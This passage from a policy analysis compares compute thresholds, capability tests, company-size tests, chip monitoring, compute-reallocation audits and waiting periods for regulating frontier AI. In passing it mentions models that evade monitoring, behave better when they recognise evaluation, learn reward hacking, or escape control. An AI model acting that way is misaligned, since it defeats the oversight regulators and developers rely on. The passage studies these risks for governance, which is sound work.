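| 10²⁶ | $70 million | The very largest runs, with few published figures | Unforeseen abilities |
| 10²⁵ | $7 million | GPT-4, GPT-5, some 2026 Claude models | Unforeseen abilities and misuse |
| 10²⁴ | $700,000 | DeepSeek's R1 and V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b | Misuse of published weights |
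| 10²³ | $70,000 | GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b, some biological models | Misuse of narrow skills |

Lowering the line from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ is the easiest step to justify. It adds models at or near the frontier, most of them from companies a regulator would already be watching. The lower line covers the efficient frontier models that McCandlish described, which matter to people worried about loss of control. It also addresses misuse by covering models that could help an attacker if their safeguards failed or someone stole their weights.

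Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would slightly more than double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, from 45–148 to 103–306. The forecasts are based on years when the largest training runs were growing fast. If leading developers keep getting more from smaller runs, lowering the threshold will matter more, because fewer models than forecast will pass 10²⁶ and those that do will be a shrinking share of the strongest models.

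The next step, lowering the line to 10²⁴ FLOP, would mainly address misuse by adding the open-weight models that follow the leaders by several months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 3% below the EU's threshold, a gap much smaller than the likely error in the estimate. Ruiloba Portilla uses an estimate that puts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about half the threshold. Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. The step would help less with loss of control, since the followers' models are usually weaker than ones their competitors have already studied.

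If this step also doubled the number of models, a 10²⁴ threshold would cover roughly 200 to 650 by the end of 2028. This crude extrapolation is probably too low, because small models are less likely to appear in public lists. Many of the added models would be ordinary commercial products or research projects.

A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover many university laboratories but still miss the first AlphaFold and most fine-tuning. A rule aimed at misuse would therefore have to impose the most paperwork on harmless projects at the scale where compute is the poorest guide to which projects are dangerous.

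### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker's 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* is the best-known critique of compute thresholds. Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, pointed out that no model in use at the time exceeded the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's executive order, so the order regulated a guess about future models instead of the harms of existing ones. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that people were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. She concluded that thresholds, as governments had designed them, would probably fail to reduce risk. Her alternatives included thresholds that move with each year's models and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

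Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. A first filter like the one Heim and Koessler recommend can be useful even if it is often wrong, and the 2024 Transformer article presents unpredictability as a reason to use thresholds.

The disagreement is partly about how much a threshold has to accomplish. A cap or an expensive duty requires compute to be a good measure of danger, and Hooker is right that it is a poor one. A threshold that only triggers tests depends on the weaker claim that larger models are more likely to surprise people. McCandlish's figures support Hooker on the choice of number, since a threshold of 10²⁶ seems to have missed some leading models. But McCandlish still regards compute as an important part of AI development, and his company wants it used to decide which developers face scrutiny.

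Her objection is stronger against rules aimed at misuse. Average ability rises fairly reliably with compute, but a particular dangerous skill may not, because a small model can learn it from a stronger model or from specialised data.

### Revising the number on a schedule

SB 53 includes a process for updating its compute threshold as it becomes outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. Secrecy around training compute makes outside verification difficult.

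The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change by regulation who was covered, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. If the report recommended a threshold that matched some dangerous capability in January 2027, the compute needed to reach that capability would have fallen three- to sixteenfold by the time the new threshold applied. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then miss models with that capability trained with as little as 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The legislature could act faster with an urgency measure, but that takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

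The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new act of parliament, which should make updates quicker. Some critics object to giving a regulator that power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that an early analysis of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, condemned the bill because the regulator could move the thresholds.

A review schedule also doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick warns of "scope creep", in which a fixed threshold covers more and more developers as compute grows. Raising the threshold would address this, and it suits a rule about the frontier. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, so it would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute with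 tests of capability. If the legislature doesn't say which risk the threshold is for, the department could recommend a change in either direction and still follow the statute.

### Following the largest run

A relative threshold, such as Kumar and Manning's (a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date), rises automatically as runs get larger and keeps the number of new models it covers fairly steady.

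To set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, a regulator has to know that run's size. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP, as Sacks suggests, the threshold would be 10²⁶ and would miss most of the Claude models of 2026. If it took 2 × 10²⁶, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ and might catch many of them. A single unusually large run could therefore exempt several competitors. This could happen without bad intent, since GPT-4.5 used more pretraining compute than GPT-5 and was the weaker model. Covering a fixed percentage of each year's models, as Hooker suggests, would make one run matter less, but the regulator would need compute figures for all the models.

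A relative threshold becomes less effective against misuse as the largest training runs grow. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after another company trains one with 10²⁸, but the rule would no longer cover it.

### Measuring ability instead

The companies have proposed two substitutes for compute. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to stay within them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he gave no starting figure. Loss falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows, so a limit on loss would go out of date more slowly than a limit in FLOP. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called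 a loss limit "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Mowshowitz shares Kaplan's objection that loss covers only pretraining, and adds that loss figures are hard to compare across developers, who use different data and split text into tokens differently. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan's comparisons support the same conclusion. According to IT之家, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general index. A limit on loss would also have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task. A rule meant to prevent loss of control could therefore make it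 more likely.

He would rather combine several measures, including general benchmarks after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the company. These assess the finished model regardless of how much compute was used to train it, which makes them the most direct answer to misuse, provided that someone tests the small models too. They are less reliable for loss of control. Kaplan notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and a model that does so may behave better in a test than it would elsewhere.

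Anthropic's draft bill combines the approaches, using size to decide which developers face testing and evidence of danger to decide whether the government can block a model. According to Baker Botts, the model would have to pose a near-term threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of losses above $1 billion, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge. This follows the principle that stronger measures need better evidence, though the standard is hard to meet. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met it unless the government could show that the same model was likely to do far worse.

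### Regulating large companies

A rule could instead depend on the developer's revenue or spending. Accountants already check revenue, and a company knows it before training begins, so this test meets the Department of Technology's criteria better than compute does. It also suits worries about loss of control, because few companies can afford frontier runs or large-scale internal use of their models, and a rule on the whole company could cover an efficient model that no compute threshold would catch. Revenue alone would miss a well-funded new laboratory with nothing to sell, which is a good reason for Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending.

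However, both SB 53 and Anthropic's framework apply the size test in addition to the compute threshold. The size test can exempt a company, but it can't bring in one whose models all fall below the threshold. A rule that covered developers who met either test would fix this, but it would also cover large companies that do little dangerous research.

California's report goes further toward regulating companies instead of models. Wiblin explains that companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. These measures target runaway progress, which might happen without any single large training run. Wiblin says the law would have to define AI research carefully, or companies could relabel it. He also notes that Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, left the cap out when he listed the parts of the report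 he welcomed.

A size test does little about misuse. A small company can publish a dangerous model's weights as easily as a large company can, and people who download and modify them have no revenue to count. The FRONTIER Act would require full licences only for developers with very high revenue and AI spending, yet some supporters of open models oppose it. Mowshowitz replies that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. Exempting small firms answers Sacks's complaint about them, but it leaves out many of the developers that a rule against misuse would need to cover.

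## Whom and what each approach would have to monitor

Inspectors can find chips, detect the electricity they draw, and ask the owners what the chips are doing, but they cannot directly observe that a training run has used 10²⁵ operations. The lower a rule sets its threshold, the smaller and more ordinary the places inspectors have to visit.

### From operations to chips

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed. Suppose a real training run gets 40% of that and lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. One H100 then does

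10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing a threshold by this figure gives the number of chips a developer needs to reach it in 90 days.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s running for 90 days | Where they would fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | A large data centre |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | Part of a commercial data centre |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 40 servers, probably in rented space |
| 10²³ | 32 | Four servers in a company's server room |
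| 10²² | 3 | One machine in an ordinary office |

A developer who can wait a year needs only a quarter as many chips.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls as training methods improve. The next table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and applies three of the published rates of progress.

| Years from now | H100s if the floor falls 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
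| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 5,300 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 890 | 130 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 | 8 |
| 4 | 400 | 25 | 1 |

At the middle rate, a government that starts by monitoring the owners of large data centres would within four years have to monitor anyone with three or four servers. Faster chips would make this happen sooner. A government that targets only the largest runs doesn't face this problem, because those runs will presumably still fill large data centres.

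### Large clusters and chip makers

Large clusters are hard to hide, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways to detect them. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing. Software using signals like these has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

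All of these methods produce errors. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. A data centre running a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way as one training a model, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

At the frontier, a regulator can tolerate such errors because clusters of 32,000 chips are rare enough for officials to visit every doubtful one. The revoked American executive order set a higher reporting threshold for cloud companies, at clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. Smaller runs are harder to pick out. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes.

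Few companies design or make advanced chips, so a government could also require them to build a meter into their chips. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A meter that resists tampering would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

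That adds up to five and a half to eight years. If the floor fell sixfold a year, the run that takes 32,000 chips today would take two chips or fewer by then. Meters could still help enforce a frontier ceiling, but they would arrive too late for most of the floors that worry people now.

### What laboratories do with their chips

A company can advance its AI by testing new algorithms, generating training data or using its own models for research, without any single run crossing a threshold. Counting its chips doesn't show how it uses them, so anyone worried about runaway AI progress has to monitor the work inside the company.

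*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would log every job on its chips, along with the person or account responsible, the type of chip, the hours used and the data involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then decide which jobs count as capabilities research, meaning any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. An outside auditor would check the result.

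The second part of the plan limits the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In the proposal's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps its chips and can earn more from them, which might make the limit easier to accept than a cap on training.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AIs doing research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

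The audit has to work even if companies want to cheat. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% could be spending 21%. They worry most about research on computers outside the company's logs and capabilities work that the company labels as something else. Both can happen without deliberate lying, since staff under a tight limit have an incentive to describe a borderline project favourably.

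Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which activities count as capabilities work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would be easy to enforce but would also discourage safety research. They prefer a narrower definition that errs on the side of counting too much, and they ignore activities that use little compute. Ignoring those activities is risky because several of the most important ideas in the field, including the Transformer, came from small experiments.

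Customer privacy also limits what an auditor can see. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, so the proposed log would show the compute they used but not what they did with it.

### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could be used to help build its successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the rule would apply only to frontier companies' models that are much more capable than earlier ones. It would exempt safety work, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

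The waiting period is very different from a cap because a company could still train and sell the new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Under a waiting period, the regulator would need to know when training ended, whether the model was enough of an advance to count, and what the company's own researchers were using it for. Knowing the last of these would require something like Dean and Larsen's logs, which record the model used for each internal job. The exemption for safety work also brings back the problem of deciding which research counts as safety.

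According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and calls it an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research speeds up once AI systems do it. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is small because research continues with the best AI system the company already uses, which is only slightly weaker. These figures come from one model with many uncertain assumptions, but the explanation is persuasive and applies to any rule that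 restricts only the newest system.

Common Dreams (2026) reports that two other critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have a much stricter bill, which would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The bill would at first apply to much the same companies as Amodei's proposal, but because its ceiling is absolute, it would have to cover more companies as the capability floor fell.

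Even a rule that covers only a few American laboratories requires some monitoring beyond them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow the leaders. They follow by training on American models' answers and reading published research, and in some cases by using smuggled chips or stolen secrets. A ceiling on the leaders gains more time if the government also stops the smuggling and theft. Amodei accordingly wants his rules to come with controls on chip exports and on China's use of foreign data centres, The National reports.

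People worried about misuse want some of these measures too, but they need them to work against much smaller buyers.

### Rented clusters

For example, American law had kept the best AI chips from Chinese companies for years, but those companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

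According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS adds up this measure of speed across chips. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China.

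A limit on a cluster's speed doesn't cap the total compute it can do over time. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would pass the 10²⁴ cap in MIRI's draft agreement after 38 days and match the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 after about five months. In a year they could do 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched a leading American model on short hacking tasks. A real developer would also need chips for experiments, so one cluster under the limit probably couldn't produce such a model in a year, but it could come close.

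The rule makes private companies do most of the monitoring. A chip supplier has to ask whether the data centre checks its customers and who ultimately owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sites networked to work as a unit count as one, and that an owner who later starts renting to restricted customers needs a licence then. Providers already renting to restricted customers have 90 days to get one.

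Training spread over many small sites weakens any rule that limits the size of a cluster.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. In its model, each additional ten percentage points of that rented compute that the rule actually stops delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule fully.

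An exemption for chips used only to recommend content could also be a large loophole. The company that runs the two biggest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that, according to ChinaTalk, is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Enforcing the exemption would require checking whether those chips were being used to recommend videos or to train models.

The rule has a bigger gap as a protection against misuse. It depends on where a customer's company is based, so a criminal group elsewhere could rent the same 760 H100s without triggering it. It also allows far more compute than most misuse needs. Those chips could fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers in about 45 minutes.

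Even if BIS extended the rule to all customers, a limit low enough to catch that job would cover every rented chip.

### Weights, accounts and queries

If rules on clusters can't reach the cheapest routes to a dangerous capability, the government has to watch finished models. While a model is private, its main protection is the developer's security, which can need a lot of work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and used part of that time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nobody has said how many of these would have helped a thief reach a model, but judging by the total, smaller laboratories with fewer security staff probably have many left to fix.

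Guarding weights is manageable as long as few companies hold dangerous ones, and a regulator could inspect those companies much as bank supervisors inspect banks. After a company publishes its weights, the regulator has little to inspect. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, most of China's leading AI companies release their best models for anyone to download, which American security rules can't prevent. The November rule also removed an export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced and BIS had said it would not enforce. As a result, American export law now does more to control chips than models.

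A provider monitoring for distillation mostly has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or suspiciously similar questions. It can't identify the accounts by volume alone. The fraudulent accounts Anthropic alleged in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and a programmer who uses an AI coding assistant every day could easily exceed that.

Identity checks would make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but they would apply to every honest customer too. Ansari points out that checks on chip rentals for training involve a few large buyers with long contracts, whereas users of a finished model send huge numbers of small requests, many written by software.

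Account checks also don't cover people who run open-weight models themselves. One H100 could work through a thousand hard questions in about two months, even at ten million reasoning tokens per question. To find that user, an inspector would have to examine a single machine that could just as well be analysing X-rays or running a shop's chatbot.

### What small-scale monitoring costs

The burden of a rule depends mostly on how many people it reaches. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s for advanced training. Those chips could support about 37 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, or 3,700 of 10²⁴, or 370,000 of 10²². An inspectorate can check 37 projects carefully, but with 370,000 it would have to rely on software and sampling, and most of what it flagged would be harmless.

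With a limit of 760 chips, the paperwork is modest. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year, though the rule's 132 pages will be a bigger burden for a small data-centre company than for a large one with its own lawyers. A limit of 32 chips would affect universities, hospitals and start-ups that have never dealt with export controls. Amodei avoids this problem by exempting small companies, which a rule against misuse can't easily do.

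Lower limits also tend to require more private information. Billing records show how many chip-hours a customer bought without revealing the customer's data or code, but checking whether someone is planning an attack with a finished model requires reading what they ask it. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual queries is much less developed than the technology. People ask these systems about their health, work and families, so many would object to having their queries read, and some would switch to open-weight models that nobody can monitor.

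The legal basis also becomes weaker. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and that the November rule appears to claim wider powers. A court might uphold that claim for foreign data centres serving Chinese companies, where national security is the obvious reason. A government would need much stronger grounds to monitor its own citizens' office computers.

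Enforcement is difficult even with the largest buyers. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The investigation is ongoing, but if officials need a criminal investigation to learn where that many chips went, they have little chance of tracing a shipment of 32 chips.

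Compute rules probably stop being useful against misuse when the number of chips a group needs falls to somewhere between 320 and 32. A group that needs 320 usually has to rent space from a company that a regulator can question, but a group that needs 32 can keep them in its own server room. At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would pass through that range between about two and a half and four years from now. Governments could extend their rules to ordinary hardware at that point, as Robin Hanson expects, or use the intervening years to adapt, so that less depends on tracking chips.
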